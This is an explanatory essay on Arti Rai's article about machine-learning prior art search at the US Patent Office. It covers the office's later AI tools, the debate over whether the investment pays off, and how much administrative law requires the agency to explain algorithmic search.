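# Arti K. Rai's "Machine Learning at the Patent Office" and its lessons for administrative law

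## What is the article about, and how was it received?

*Machine Learning at the Patent Office* is an essay by the American law professor Arti K. Rai on how the United States Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office) might use software that learns from data, and how much the agency must then explain. It appeared in July 2019 in the Iowa Law Review, at volume 104, page 2617, as part of a symposium called "Administering Patent Law". The Patent Office decides whether an inventor gets a patent, a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. To decide, an examiner at the office has to find out what the public already knew before the application arrived. Patent lawyers call that knowledge the prior art, and Rai wants machine learning to help examiners search it.

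Rai holds the Elvin R. Latty chair at Duke Law School and writes on patent law and administrative law. According to MDWiki's *Arti K. Rai*, she worked on Barack Obama's presidential transition, advised on the Patent Office at the Department of Commerce, and in the early 2000s was a leading academic advocate of letting outsiders oppose patents after they are granted.

By 2019 legal scholars had written a great deal about government algorithms. Much of this work was critical, and much of it concerned predictive policing and criminal risk assessment, where a biased or mistaken prediction can deprive people of their liberty. Rai instead examines prior art search, where those concerns are weaker. A tool that ranks old documents does not sort people by race or sex, an applicant has no property right in an application, and a human examiner still makes the decision. She therefore argues that prior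 art search should be an "easy case" for machine learning in government, and a good investment, since better searches at the start could reduce litigation later. It has proved harder in practice. The Patent Office wanted any tool to be transparent to the general public. Rai thinks the law does not require this, and she expects it to deter private suppliers and help applicants game the system. The office's examiners also have a fairly powerful union, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which reviews its decisions, watches it closely. Rai still concludes that machine learning is "well worth a try" there and at other agencies that handle large volumes of scientific and technical information.

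### From application to decision

A patent application contains a description of the invention, usually drawings, and a set of claims, the numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to control. The Patent Office first classifies the application by subject, using a scheme it developed with the European Patent Office that has more than 250,000 codes arranged in a tree. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Government by Algorithm*, a study of how federal agencies use AI, give the example of the section "Physics", which contains the class "Measuring Instruments", which has subclasses for measuring length, distance and volume. The code determines which group of examiners, called an art unit, receives the application. It also influences where the examiner searches, so a wrong code can misdirect the whole search. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for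 Congress, surveyed examiners in 2015, 75% said they had come across misclassified applications, though that figure does not measure how often misclassification happens.

The examiner then looks for documents that would defeat the claims for lack of novelty or for obviousness. A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier source discloses every element of it. It fails for obviousness if the invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field who knew the prior art. Suppose the claim is for a heart valve with a polymer flap and a built-in pressure sensor. One earlier article that describes a valve with both features would show that the claim is not novel. If one article describes the flap and another describes a valve with a sensor, the examiner can still reject the claim by showing that a skilled person would have thought it obvious to combine the two. Only "analogous"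 art counts towards obviousness, which means documents from the inventor's own field or documents reasonably pertinent to the problem the inventor was trying to solve. An examiner who can't find one document that discloses the whole invention therefore needs several partial matches, which may come from different fields and use different vocabularies.

Most of this work falls on the agency. Applicants must disclose material prior art that they know about, but the law does not require them to search for it. The Patent Office employed 8,185 examiners at the end of 2018 and received 643,349 filings that year, about 79 per examiner. Engstrom and colleagues put the average time per application at 19 hours. An examiner who finds documents that undermine the application writes a rejection that cites them and gives the grounds. The applicant can argue back or narrow the claims, and there may be several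 rounds before the examiner allows the application or the applicant abandons it.

### Keyword search and concept search

When Rai wrote, examiners searched mainly with two programs called EAST and WEST. Both use Boolean search, in which the examiner types words joined by AND, OR and NOT, and the program returns exactly the documents that satisfy the expression. This gives examiners control, because they can see exactly why each document came up, but it misses documents that describe the same thing in other words.

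Applicants have reasons to use other words. Rai quotes computer scientists at the Patent Office on the "abstract vocabulary" that applicants invent for their claims, and she cites outside researchers who say that jargon makes an old idea look new and vague terms widen the patent. The problem is especially bad in software because its terminology is so inconsistent. Rai had met the problem in her own research. In 2009 she, John Allison and Bhaven Sampat compared the software patents identified by a keyword search with those Allison had identified by studying patents individually, and found little overlap.

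Researchers measure a search's performance by its precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and its recall, the share of relevant documents that it retrieves. If ten documents bear on a claim, and a search returns forty documents including eight of those ten, its precision is 20% and its recall is 80%. Low precision wastes examiners' time, but low recall is arguably worse for the patent system, because a missing document may be the one that would have defeated the claim, and nobody may notice until a competitor finds it during litigation.

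In a 2009 study that Rai cites, the law professor Andrew Chin noted that keyword search can do badly on either measure. Chin also found, from the records of nearly 3.3 million patents, that examiners relied on it more and more throughout 1990 to 2007. Examiners knew its limits. In the 2015 survey, 76% of them thought that a search engine that automatically looked for related concepts and synonyms would make their searches easier.

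That is the idea of concept search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning instead of requiring the same words. Rai illustrates it with latent semantic analysis, a well-established method that she calls relatively "low-tech." It assumes that words which often occur in the same documents have related meanings. In her example, if "gene" and "encode" keep turning up together, the software can link them into a single concept and then associate all the documents that use it. Three very short documents are enough to show how this works. The table records which words each one contains.

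| Word | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gene | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| encode | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| valve | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A keyword search for "gene" uses only the first row and returns document 1. Latent semantic analysis begins by breaking the whole table into components, with a standard technique from linear algebra called singular value decomposition. Each component is a weighted mixture of words, and its singular value measures how much of the table's content it accounts for. In this case the singular values are 1.618, 1 and 0.618:

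- The component with value 1.618 combines "gene" (weight 0.53) and "encode" (weight 0.85).
- The component with value 1 consists of "valve" alone.
- The component with value 0.618 sets "gene" against "encode", with weights of opposite sign, so it holds the information that tells those two words apart.

The analyst keeps the two largest components and discards the smallest. This leaves a space with two concepts, one for "gene" and "encode" together and one for "valve", and every document or query has a coordinate on each. The query "gene" lies at (0.53, 0), document 1 at (1.38, 0), document 2 at (0.85, 0) and document 3 at (0, 1). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of these points, seen from the origin. It equals 1 when they lie in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The query's similarity to documents 1, 2 and 3 is therefore 1, 1 and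 0. Before the reduction it was 0.71, 0 and 0. Document 2 now ties for first place, although it does not contain "gene", because it contains "encode", which appears with "gene" in document 1.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what document 2 is about. If it concerns DNA, recall has risen from one half to 1 and precision has stayed at 1. But engineers also encode video, and if document 2 is a patent on video compression, the method has added a false positive and precision has dropped to one half. Such mistakes are less likely in a larger collection, though still possible, because video patents would also contain words like "pixel" and "frame" that help distinguish them from genetics patents. Tracing why a document ranks where it does is easy in a table with nine cells, but it becomes harder with many thousands of words and far more than two concepts.

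Rai suggests that patent search software could also learn from examiners' past rejections. When an examiner rejects an application on the basis of earlier documents, the record shows which text came close to which claim. Software could link the words of rejected applications to the words of the documents cited against them, then use those links to find the prior art most likely to defeat a new application. She also mentions newer techniques, such as Word2Vec and Doc2Vec, which represent words or documents as points in a space. Engstrom and colleagues describe a tool that such techniques could make possible, in which an examiner could paste in an entire claim as the query and search patents, foreign patents and scientific articles together.

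### Reception

Rai presented versions of the argument at a Duke symposium on AI in the administrative state in May 2018, at the annual Intellectual Property Scholars Conference, and at the Iowa symposium on 5 October 2018. In *Administering Patent Law*, his introduction to the published papers, Jason Rantanen (2019) called her essay and Colleen Chien's proposal for policy experiments at agencies perhaps the "most far-looking contributions". Another contributor quoted the remark in a Notice & Comment blog post, *Iowa Law Review Symposium Issue*, and called the symposium "terrific". Both writers took part in the event, so their praise is weak evidence of what the wider field thought.

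Santa Clara University's law school hosts a copy of Rai's essay labelled "Panel 5", apparently as material for a conference panel. In January 2020, Rai returned to the subject in slides for the Association of American Law Schools, *Regulation and Machine Learning at the "Frontiers of Science"*. She discussed the Patent Office alongside the Food and Drug Administration, asking of both how public capacity compares with private capacity and how secrecy relates to accountability. In her account, machine learning adds complexity, and complexity and secrecy reinforce each other.

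The most substantial early use of the essay came a month later, in *Government by Algorithm*. Engstrom and colleagues submitted this report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements. The chapter on the Patent Office cites Rai in nine endnotes, some of them to a draft from December 2018. It relies on her account of the time pressure on examiners, the strength of their union and the reasons the union might resist new tools, and on her view that explainability is a worthwhile goal even where the law does not require it. It also quotes her warning that a search tool will fall short if it doesn't account for how quickly AI is raising the skill of the average practitioner. Rai had written that legal scholars had largely not examined the Patent Office's experiments, which probably helps to explain why the report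 relied on her for facts as well as arguments.

The report goes further than Rai's article on one of those facts. It states that the Patent Office never deployed Sigma, a search tool built by its own computer scientists, because Sigma made only examiners with a computer science background more efficient. Rai called it "unclear" whether the agency had ever deployed the tool, and the experiment she described took place with business school students, not examiners. The endnote also cites a Patent Office slide presentation, which may be the source of the claim about deployment. Still, the report's sentence should not be read as a finding about how examiners themselves fared with Sigma.

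A second report to the Administrative Conference, Cary Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* (December 2020), compares the failings of algorithms with those of the human officials they would assist or replace. Rai had thanked Coglianese for comments on her essay. In his survey of what agencies were already doing, he cites it as further reading on the Patent Office's backlog of applications and the risk of wrongly granting or denying patents. Direct replies to the essay are hard to find. Coglianese uses it as background. Engstrom and colleagues largely share Rai's view of the law, but add the concern that supervisors and later examiners will learn less from an examiner's search notes once software does more of the searching.

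## Has machine-learning search been worth the investment?

Better search software matters only if better patent search is worth paying for. Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) argued that on the whole it is not. Very few patents are ever litigated or licensed. Most go unused or serve uncontroversial purposes such as raising finance. Examining every application more closely would therefore spend most of the money on patents whose validity never matters, and Lemley thought society would do better to let judges look hard at the few that do matter. He called the Patent Office "rationally ignorant" of whether the patents it issues are valid. Rai mentions a related argument from the economist Joshua Gans and his co-authors, in which the office grants applications freely and renewal fees lead owners to drop the patents not worth keeping. She objects that a patent of little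 use to society can still be worth a lot to an owner who wants to sue people with it.

Lemley roughly guessed some of his numbers. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced those guesses with estimates from the office's own records and reached the opposite conclusion. They start from examiners' lack of time. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a good reason to reject it will tend to allow it. According to a review in Jotwell, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examiners' time would cost $660 million a year, paid by applicants through fees, and would save more than $900 million. The savings would come partly from fewer rounds of argument at the office and partly from less litigation over patents it should never have granted.

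The cost figure in this estimate looks fairly robust. Frakes and Wasserman multiply examiners' base salaries by 2.04 to allow for benefits, office space, turnover and management. The *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* repeats the calculation with multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5. If the whole $660 million scales with the multiplier, the range is about $485 million to $809 million, which is below $900 million.

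The savings are harder to estimate because they depend on how many invalid patents the extra hours would stop. When the two professors briefed congressional staff in October 2019, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) objected to their "bad patents" premise, which it considered very damaging to the patent system. The objection is more to the framing than to the arithmetic, but it is uncertain how many patents are invalid. The Government Accountability Office's *Intellectual Property* (2025) cites a study in which courts invalidated about 40% of the patents challenged before them. The Patent Office replies that accused infringers often take licences on strong patents and fight the weak ones, so the rate for patents in general could be much lower.

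### From hours to software

Rai reasons that software would also be cost-effective if it could produce the same savings for less than $660 million a year. The logic is hard to fault, but Frakes and Wasserman estimated only the effect of extra hours, not the effect of software.

If doubling examiners' hours would save B dollars a year, and software costing C dollars a year would deliver a fraction f of that saving, the software is worth buying whenever f × B is greater than C. With B at $900 million, a tool that delivered a tenth of the saving would be worth up to $90 million a year. Rai's condition (the full saving, for less than $660 million) is therefore stricter than necessary for her argument. But f is unknown, and it could be negative if the tool wastes more of examiners' time than it saves.

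f is probably well below 1. Extra hours help with everything an examiner does, whereas search takes up 40% to 50% of an examiner's time, according to GAO. If the savings were spread evenly over an examiner's tasks, even perfect search software could capture no more than about $450 million of them. This ceiling is crude and may be too low, because a good rejection depends so heavily on the documents it cites. Software also can't do all of the search, since someone still has to read the documents a concept search finds and compare them with the claims. An examiner with no time to read gains little from a longer list of documents, so better tools may be worth most to examiners who also have more hours.

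In a footnote, Rai considers whether AI might also make litigation cheaper, which would shrink the savings from avoiding it. She answers that litigation costs would have to fall by a substantially larger percentage than examination costs to undermine the argument, and she sees no reason to expect this.

### The obstacles Rai foresaw

Examiners wanted help with prior art search, but their demand for a tool is not evidence that it would work. In GAO's 2015 survey of a stratified random sample of 3,336 examiners, which had an 80% response rate, 67% said they had somewhat or much less time than they needed for prior art search. Three quarters expected concept search to help. Only an estimated 42% always or often received applications in subjects where they already knew the prior art from their education or earlier work.

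The office was trying to build one at the time. Sigma, its in-house tool, let an examiner choose which parts of an application to emphasize (the title, abstract, claims or description), picked out the application's most distinctive terms and retrieved documents that shared them. It also displayed indicators of each result's relevance, such as whether it shared a classification code with the application or cited the same patents. Some of this was not machine learning. Sigma took its synonyms from WordNet, a general dictionary, though the team began adding pairs of words that examiners had used together in past searches. By November 2018 the director, Andrei Iancu, was describing tests of another product, Unity, which would search patents, other publications and images together.

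Rai thought that staff skills might help explain why Sigma seems not to have been widely adopted, since only the business school students with a computer science background had searched more efficiently with it. She borrowed the term "absorptive capacity" from research on innovation to describe the skills an organization needs before it can use a new technique. The examiners' union was another possible obstacle, because examiners might fear that management would use the tool to cut their hours or their numbers. In principle, though, the union had no reason to oppose a tool that improved searches within the same hours, and examiners might enjoy their work more if they could spend longer on legal reasoning.

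Rai's worries about training data are more fundamental, because money and goodwill would not remove them. Software trained on past rejections learns from searches that examiners did in a hurry. If they missed the best document, the software will treat a worse one as the right answer. The data also become outdated, because inventors often combine fields that used to be separate. Once a combination becomes standard, older searches are a poor guide to where the relevant art lies. Rai proposes adding cases in which invalidating art that the examiner had missed came before a court or the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (the office's internal tribunal). These cases correct known errors in the data, but they cover only patents that somebody thought worth challenging.

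GAO's later work suggests that the data problem has persisted. For its 2025 report, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, and in most of the groups participants said they often did not have time to complete a thorough search. Misclassified applications add to the problem because, once granted, they become prior art filed in the wrong place, so they clutter some search results and are missing from others.

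### What the office deployed

Despite these obstacles, the office put AI tools into use. Most of the dates below come from *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (Squires 2026), testimony the office's director gave to a House subcommittee in March 2026.

| Date | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Automated routing | Compares an application's classification codes with an examiner's past cases to decide who gets it |
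| 2021 | Automatic classification | Assigns the classification codes |
| 2021 | More Like This Document | Starts from a document the examiner has already found and recommends similar ones |
| 2022 | Similarity Search | Starts from the text of the application and finds similar US and foreign patent documents |
| Summer 2025 | DesignVision | Finds images similar to those in a design application |

*AI Use at the USPTO*, a page by the law firm OBWB, points out that Similarity Search uses only text, while a design patent protects what the drawings show. DesignVision fills this gap. In February 2026 the office added three enhanced tools for Similarity Search. The biggest change was a July 2025 rule that made AI search mandatory for every patent application.

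Until then, examiners could largely choose whether to use the AI features. By September 2023 they had run more than 1.3 million queries with them, according to GAO. In Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025), a senior patent official reported almost 850,000 uses between March 2024 and February 2025, presumably of the AI features alone. The office had 8,944 examiners at the end of September 2024, so the average was about 95 uses per examiner over the year, or slightly under two a week. That is modest for people who spend so much of their time searching.

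Examiners' opinions of the tools were poor. The office surveys a random sample of more than 700 examiners twice a year, and in the January to March 2024 survey, 46% said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the tools for prior art search. That question covered both old and new tools, and examiners in GAO's focus groups complained mostly of crashes and buttons that stopped working. The surveys for fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) are more directly relevant. GAO summarized them as finding that the AI tools then available "prolong examination time" and were "not yet useful". An official told GAO that the main AI tool for examiners was More Like This. All of these surveys predate the versions that arrived in 2026, so they don't measure how examiners rate them.

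Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic Backchannel*, studied examiners' views on the Reddit forum r/PatentExaminer. They used a language model to sort 4,034 discussion threads, then read the 134 from 2019 to 2025 that concerned AI. Participants said similarity search was unreliable for finding relevant prior art, and some said they rarely used it. Others asked whether the office should fix its servers before buying more AI. AI also came up often in threads about job security, a concern much like the one Rai had expected from the union. The researchers warn that not everyone on the forum is an examiner, that the examiners who post may not be typical, and that people's posts may not match what they do at work. The study is useful for identifying complaints but cannot show how common they are.

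### Has anyone measured better search?

The patent office told GAO that AI strengthens search and helps make up for examiners' limited time. The office collected data on how often examiners used the AI tools, but GAO found in April 2025 that the office had not assessed whether the tools led them to more appropriate prior art. Without that assessment, nobody can estimate f or apply Rai's test.

The closest thing to an outcome measure concerns examiners' time. In 2019 the office gave examiners about 9% more time per application on average. It later reported that the number of office actions (examiners' formal decision letters) that failed to comply with patentability requirements fell by 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal year 2023. This appears to support Frakes and Wasserman, but the office also introduced its first AI search tools and changed how it appraises examiners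 over the same years, and it did not separate the effects. Its officials told GAO that giving examiners still more time brings diminishing returns.

In his testimony, Squires claimed one direct benefit, that examiners were citing foreign prior art more often, but he gave no figures. This is plausible because a tool that ranks US and foreign documents together should find patents an examiner would not have thought to look for. But a foreign document improves the examination only if it is closer to the application's claims than what the examiner would have cited anyway.

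A proper comparison would not be very difficult. Since 2022 the office has had a research unit that tests ideas under controlled conditions, with 36 examiners in 2024. One test examined whether the lists of prior art that applicants submit affect decisions. One group searched before looking at the list, while another ignored the list until they had decided whether the application was patentable. About 93% of the second group kept their first decision after reading the list. The unit could test AI search similarly, by having some examiners search without it and asking independent reviewers to compare the documents found. The 2025 mandate makes such a study more awkward, because ordinary examination no longer produces searches done without AI.

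### The automated search pilot

In October 2025 the office began sending AI search results to applicants as well, through the Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot. WilmerHale's *USPTO Operations* (2025) dates the launch to 8 October. The pilot was open to new utility applications (those covering how an invention works, not how it looks) filed between 20 October 2025 and 20 April 2026, but not to applications that continued an earlier one. Applicants had to submit a petition and pay a fee on the day they filed the application, and they received a search report before an examiner began work (Mondaq, 2025).

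The software searched patent databases using the application's text and classification codes. Its report listed up to ten documents, according to Briefly's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool*, and the applicant did not have to respond to it. An applicant who saw a damaging document could narrow the claims or abandon the application before the first rejection. This is a sensible place to look for savings, because avoiding a round of argument saves money for both the applicant and the office.

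The pilot was small. The office capped it at 200 applications in each of its nine technology centers, the large divisions into which it groups examiners by field. That allows at most 1,800 applications, less than 0.4% of the roughly 475,000 that the office received in fiscal year 2025. Participants also chose and paid to take part, so they may have been unusually willing to act on the results. Squires testified in March 2026 that the office would use the pilot's results to decide what to do next. Its record of evaluating pilots is mixed. GAO reviewed 14 in 2025 and found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven to decide whether to expand them.

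### Generative tools, agents and the backlog

Newer tools do more than search. Scout, a language model application the office built for its staff, had just over 200 users in June 2025. Will (2026), in *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*, reports that it had more than 7,000 daily and weekly users by September 2026. Another tool had summarized over 100,000 applications for examiners, and the office was looking at software to draft office actions. The office also launched a trademark tool, Class ACT, in March 2026. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) reports that it immediately assigns classes and search codes to applications that used to wait several months for them. A better prior art search is much harder to observe than this time saving, because the evidence of a bad search may only appear years later in court.

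In October 2026 the office turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, quotes Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, as saying that agents could shorten the review process to one year, less than half the 27.9 months that the average application took in February 2026. This is a forecast about speed, while Rai's case was about accuracy.

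Speed has become the office's main concern because of its backlog of unexamined applications, which reached about 838,000 in January 2025. The office responded by giving each examiner more applications, cutting training and using AI search more widely, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026). By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, but the average wait for a final decision had risen by 11% since January 2025. Squires had told Congress to expect longer waits for a time because examiners were working through the oldest cases first. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests to continue examination after a final rejection had risen sharply by September 2026, partly because the office was getting through new applications faster. This doesn't show that AI search has failed, but Frakes and Wasserman expected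 some of the savings to come from fewer such requests.

Staffing is the other difficulty. The share of examiners who leave each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal year 2025. GAO thinks that unless this rate falls, the office is unlikely to reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031. In March 2026 the office's commissioners spoke of hiring about 900 examiners that fiscal year and 1,100 the next (Robertson, 2026, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*). But the office has been cutting the training that new examiners need, and this is a bad time to do so if Rai was right about absorptive capacity.

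The office has also moved away from giving examiners more time, the remedy whose cost Frakes and Wasserman estimated. JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025) explains that examiners must now meet 100% of their production goals, up from 95%, with no matching rise in pay. An examiner who was just meeting the old minimum now has about 5% less time per application, a loss of roughly half the time the office added in 2019. Rai had proposed software as a cheaper way to get the benefit of more hours, but it has arrived alongside a cut in hours. Examiners may therefore be using any improvement in search to get through more applications instead of examining each one better.

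## How much must an agency explain when software finds the evidence?

The internal memo *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025) confirms that examiners must now run Similarity Search on utility and plant applications. An applicant who receives a rejection may therefore want to know how software picked the documents cited in it. Rai thinks the office owes applicants some explanation, but usually not much.

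Rai treats explainability as a spectrum. At one end, the relevant people can fully understand how a system reached its output, and at the other they cannot follow it at all. The two main obstacles to full explainability are secrecy and complexity. A supplier may treat the source code, training data or finished model as trade secrets, and even an expert who had all of these may be unable to make sense of them. Disclosure removes the secrecy but does little about the complexity. The source code of a learning algorithm shows how the system learns, but the rule it has learned is in the trained model. In a footnote, Rai adds that people may see which correlations a model relies on and still find them inexplicable.

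A partial explanation can be enough. Rai suggests an agency could state the model's purpose and which inputs most influenced a particular result. How much more the agency must explain depends on constitutional law and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them.

### Due process and the stakes

The US Constitution bars the government from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. To decide what process an agency owes, courts use a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private interest at stake, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a wrong decision, and its cost to the government. Explaining an algorithm is one possible safeguard. Roughly, an agency owes an explanation if it would prevent enough serious mistakes to justify the expense.

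Rai discusses two cases with contrasting outcomes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a criminal defendant in Wisconsin objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. He argued that he could not challenge its scientific validity because its workings were secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim. The court thought it was enough that he had his own risk scores, a public guide to the kinds of information behind them, and a list of 21 questions about criminal history. But it restricted how judges could use the scores and required a written warning about their limitations. In a concurring opinion quoted in the law professor Ashley Deeks's *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem".

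The other case came from Houston, where a school district rated teachers with a secret algorithm and could dismiss them over their scores. In 2017 a federal court refused to rule for the district on the teachers' due process claim without a trial. According to Rai, the court held that teachers who faced dismissal had a right to challenge the algorithm and the data behind their scores.

These results may differ because of how heavily each decision relied on the score and how much the person could check. Loomis could look for mistakes in the information about him, and the court limited the role of his score. The teachers could lose their jobs over a calculation they could not examine. The stakes alone don't explain the results, since Loomis faced prison, which is worse than losing a job.

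Rai concludes that agencies should explain more when the stakes are higher. For high-stakes decisions, especially where gaming is not a concern, policymakers may want to avoid models that nobody can explain to the people affected. They could use prizes or public funding to get simple, transparent models instead. For decisions that matter less to individuals, a complex model's gains in efficiency, and perhaps accuracy, may be worth some loss of explainability. This is sensible policy, though *Loomis* shows that courts do not always follow it.

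### The duty to give reasons

The APA adds a duty that applies even when no one's liberty or property is at stake. Courts can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court interpreted this to require reasoned decision-making, meaning that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Courts also review the support for the facts themselves. In formal proceedings, which resemble trials, they look for "substantial evidence", or enough for a reasonable person to accept the finding. In informal proceedings such as patent examination, they ordinarily apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard to the facts too. Under both standards, a court can uphold a finding it would not have made itself.

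For patent applicants, the APA matters more than the Constitution. A patent application, unlike a granted patent, is not property, and it is unsettled whether people who apply for a government benefit have any due process rights. Rai mentions scholars who argue that the government should at least avoid grossly irregular treatment of applicants. The APA almost certainly requires more than that, particularly as the Federal Circuit applies it.

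The content of the prior art is a question of fact. Under ordinary administrative law the Federal Circuit would review such questions under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, but it applies the substantial-evidence standard. The two differ little in theory, but Rai says the court has sometimes used the substantial-evidence standard to scrutinize examiners very closely. Until the Supreme Court's decision in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Federal Circuit routinely insisted that examiners produce explicit documentary evidence of a motivation to combine earlier documents. In a later case the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, worried that the Federal Circuit was drifting back towards "rigid and mandatory formulas".

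The Federal Circuit also treats obviousness as ultimately a question of law and decides it without deference. Judges who distrusted machine learning could use that power to overturn a rejection. The *State Farm* requirement has been less of a threat. When Rai searched the court's decisions for the phrase "reasoned decisionmaking", she found only one, from 2002, that applied the requirement to an initial examination.

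### What *Loper Bright* changed

When Rai wrote, some scholars expected the Supreme Court to become much stricter with agencies. It did so in one respect in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means. But the majority noted that the APA still requires deferential review of agencies' policymaking and factfinding, and it kept the requirement that agencies engage in reasoned decision-making.

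This should make little difference to prior art search. A document's relevance is mostly factual, and the Federal Circuit was already deciding obviousness without deference. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025), an environmental case. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* quotes the Court as saying that the deferential standard usually applies when an agency exercises discretion granted by statute. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Calls for Judicial Deference to Agencies' Factual Findings* concludes that *Loper Bright* did not change how courts review factual findings.

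It is not entirely clear where legal questions end and deferential review begins. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, warns that courts could replace experts' policy judgments with their own, but could also start deferential review too early. A patent appeal could raise a similar problem if the parties disagreed about both what the analogous-art test means and how it applies to a document.

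### A document from the inventor's own field

Suppose Similarity Search returns two articles about artificial heart valves for the heart valve claim, one describing the polymer flap and the other the pressure sensor. The examiner reads them, rejects the claim as obvious, and explains why a skilled person would have combined them.

The applicant might reply that the second article doesn't really describe a pressure sensor, or that the sensor would stop the flap from closing. People can settle both disputes by reading the articles and considering evidence about valve design. Knowing whether the software ranked the second article third or thirtieth would not help them. Rai therefore thinks that in many cases the office could persuasively call the algorithm's explainability "largely irrelevant", because the examiner's reasoning about the documents is what matters.

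A federal court has already treated search software in much this way. In *Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), which Deeks cites, the court accepted the use of algorithms to search electronic documents for a lawsuit. It held that *Daubert*, the test for admitting expert evidence, did not apply at the search stage because nobody was yet introducing the documents as evidence. A patent search similarly comes before any argument about what the documents prove. The comparison is weaker for documents the search misses, because a lawsuit has an opposing party with a reason to look for gaps and patent examination does not.

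### A document from a distant field

Now suppose the software returns an article about irrigation pipes. The article describes a one-way valve with a polymer flap and a pressure sensor, but not a heart valve, so it does not show that the claim lacks novelty. The examiner instead uses it to reject the claim as obvious. The applicant objects that a designer of heart valves would never have consulted it. Since the article comes from another field, it counts as analogous art only if it is reasonably pertinent to the problem the inventor was trying to solve.

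Rai suggests that the office could first point to references that the application and the article both cite. If it had to argue that the two were conceptually similar, it might need to explain why the software matched them. A relatively simple model would make this easier. The office could describe the learning method, the kind of training data and the rules that linked the documents, probably without revealing the source code or the data themselves.

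In the earlier three-document example, the explanation for retrieving document 2 would be that "gene" and "encode" appear together in document 1. If document 2 was about video compression, that explanation would show that the match was an accident of vocabulary. But a large model may draw on many thousands of such links, and there may be no short list of them that accounts for the result.

Recent cases suggest that the office could usually defend its use of a document from a distant field without explaining the software that found it. In August 2026 the Federal Circuit considered a patent on measuring television audiences with a camera. The case came from inter partes review, in which someone asks the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a granted patent. The challenger relied on a scientific article about how image resolution affects the analysis of facial expressions. Nielsen, which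 owned the patent, replied that its inventor had instead faced the problem of heat, power use and annoyance caused by switching on a light too often.

Judge Dyk (2026), in *The Nielsen Company (US), LLC v. TVision Insights, Inc*, upheld the Board's view that the patent also concerned facial detection and that the article was pertinent to it. The relevant problems can include ones not named in the patent. Nielsen also complained that it had not received the notice of this argument that the APA requires. The court disagreed, partly because Nielsen had responded to the argument. Dyk quotes an earlier decision under which a court may consider where a skilled person would reasonably look and what they would reasonably search for. These are questions about how engineers work, which the office can answer with ordinary evidence.

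Other decisions point the same way:

- In *Donner v. Pro Stage Gear* (2020), the challenged patent covered a mounting board for guitar pedals, and the earlier document concerned electrical relays. Knobbe Martens' *Donner Technology, LLC v. Pro Stage Gear, LLC* reports that the Federal Circuit set aside the Board's decision that the challenger had failed to show the document was analogous.
- In *Airbus v. Firepass* (2019), the Board had refused to consider four background documents offered as evidence of what a skilled person knew. Winston & Strawn explains that the Federal Circuit told it to reconsider. The office could use such documents to show that valve designers do read about pipes.
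- Crouch (2024), in *The Analogous Art Doctrine Post-KSR*, describes a short decision in which the court upheld the Board's findings that a document was both in the inventor's field and pertinent to the inventor's problem.

All of these cases concern patents that the office had already granted, but the analogous-art test is the same in examination.

A similarity score would be weak evidence on this test even if the office could explain it perfectly. In *Sanofi v. Mylan* (2023), as Finnegan explains, the Federal Circuit held that a challenger must compare the earlier document with the disputed patent, not with another earlier document. More Like This Document starts from a document the examiner has already found, so its score makes the wrong comparison. Similarity Search starts from the application, but the application describes the solution as well as the problem. The irrigation article might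 score highly only because it has the same flap and sensor, which the inventor had not thought of combining in a heart valve when starting work on the problem. A high score may therefore be a product of hindsight, and the Federal Circuit has said, in a statement quoted by ptab.us, that the analogous-art inquiry "is meant to defend against hindsight".

This could change if engineers come to rely on concept search themselves. The office could then argue that its software finds what a skilled person would have found, and it would need to show that the two kinds of search were alike. Neither a court nor the Board seems to have ruled yet on whether art found by AI needs any special explanation.

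### How much should judges ask for?

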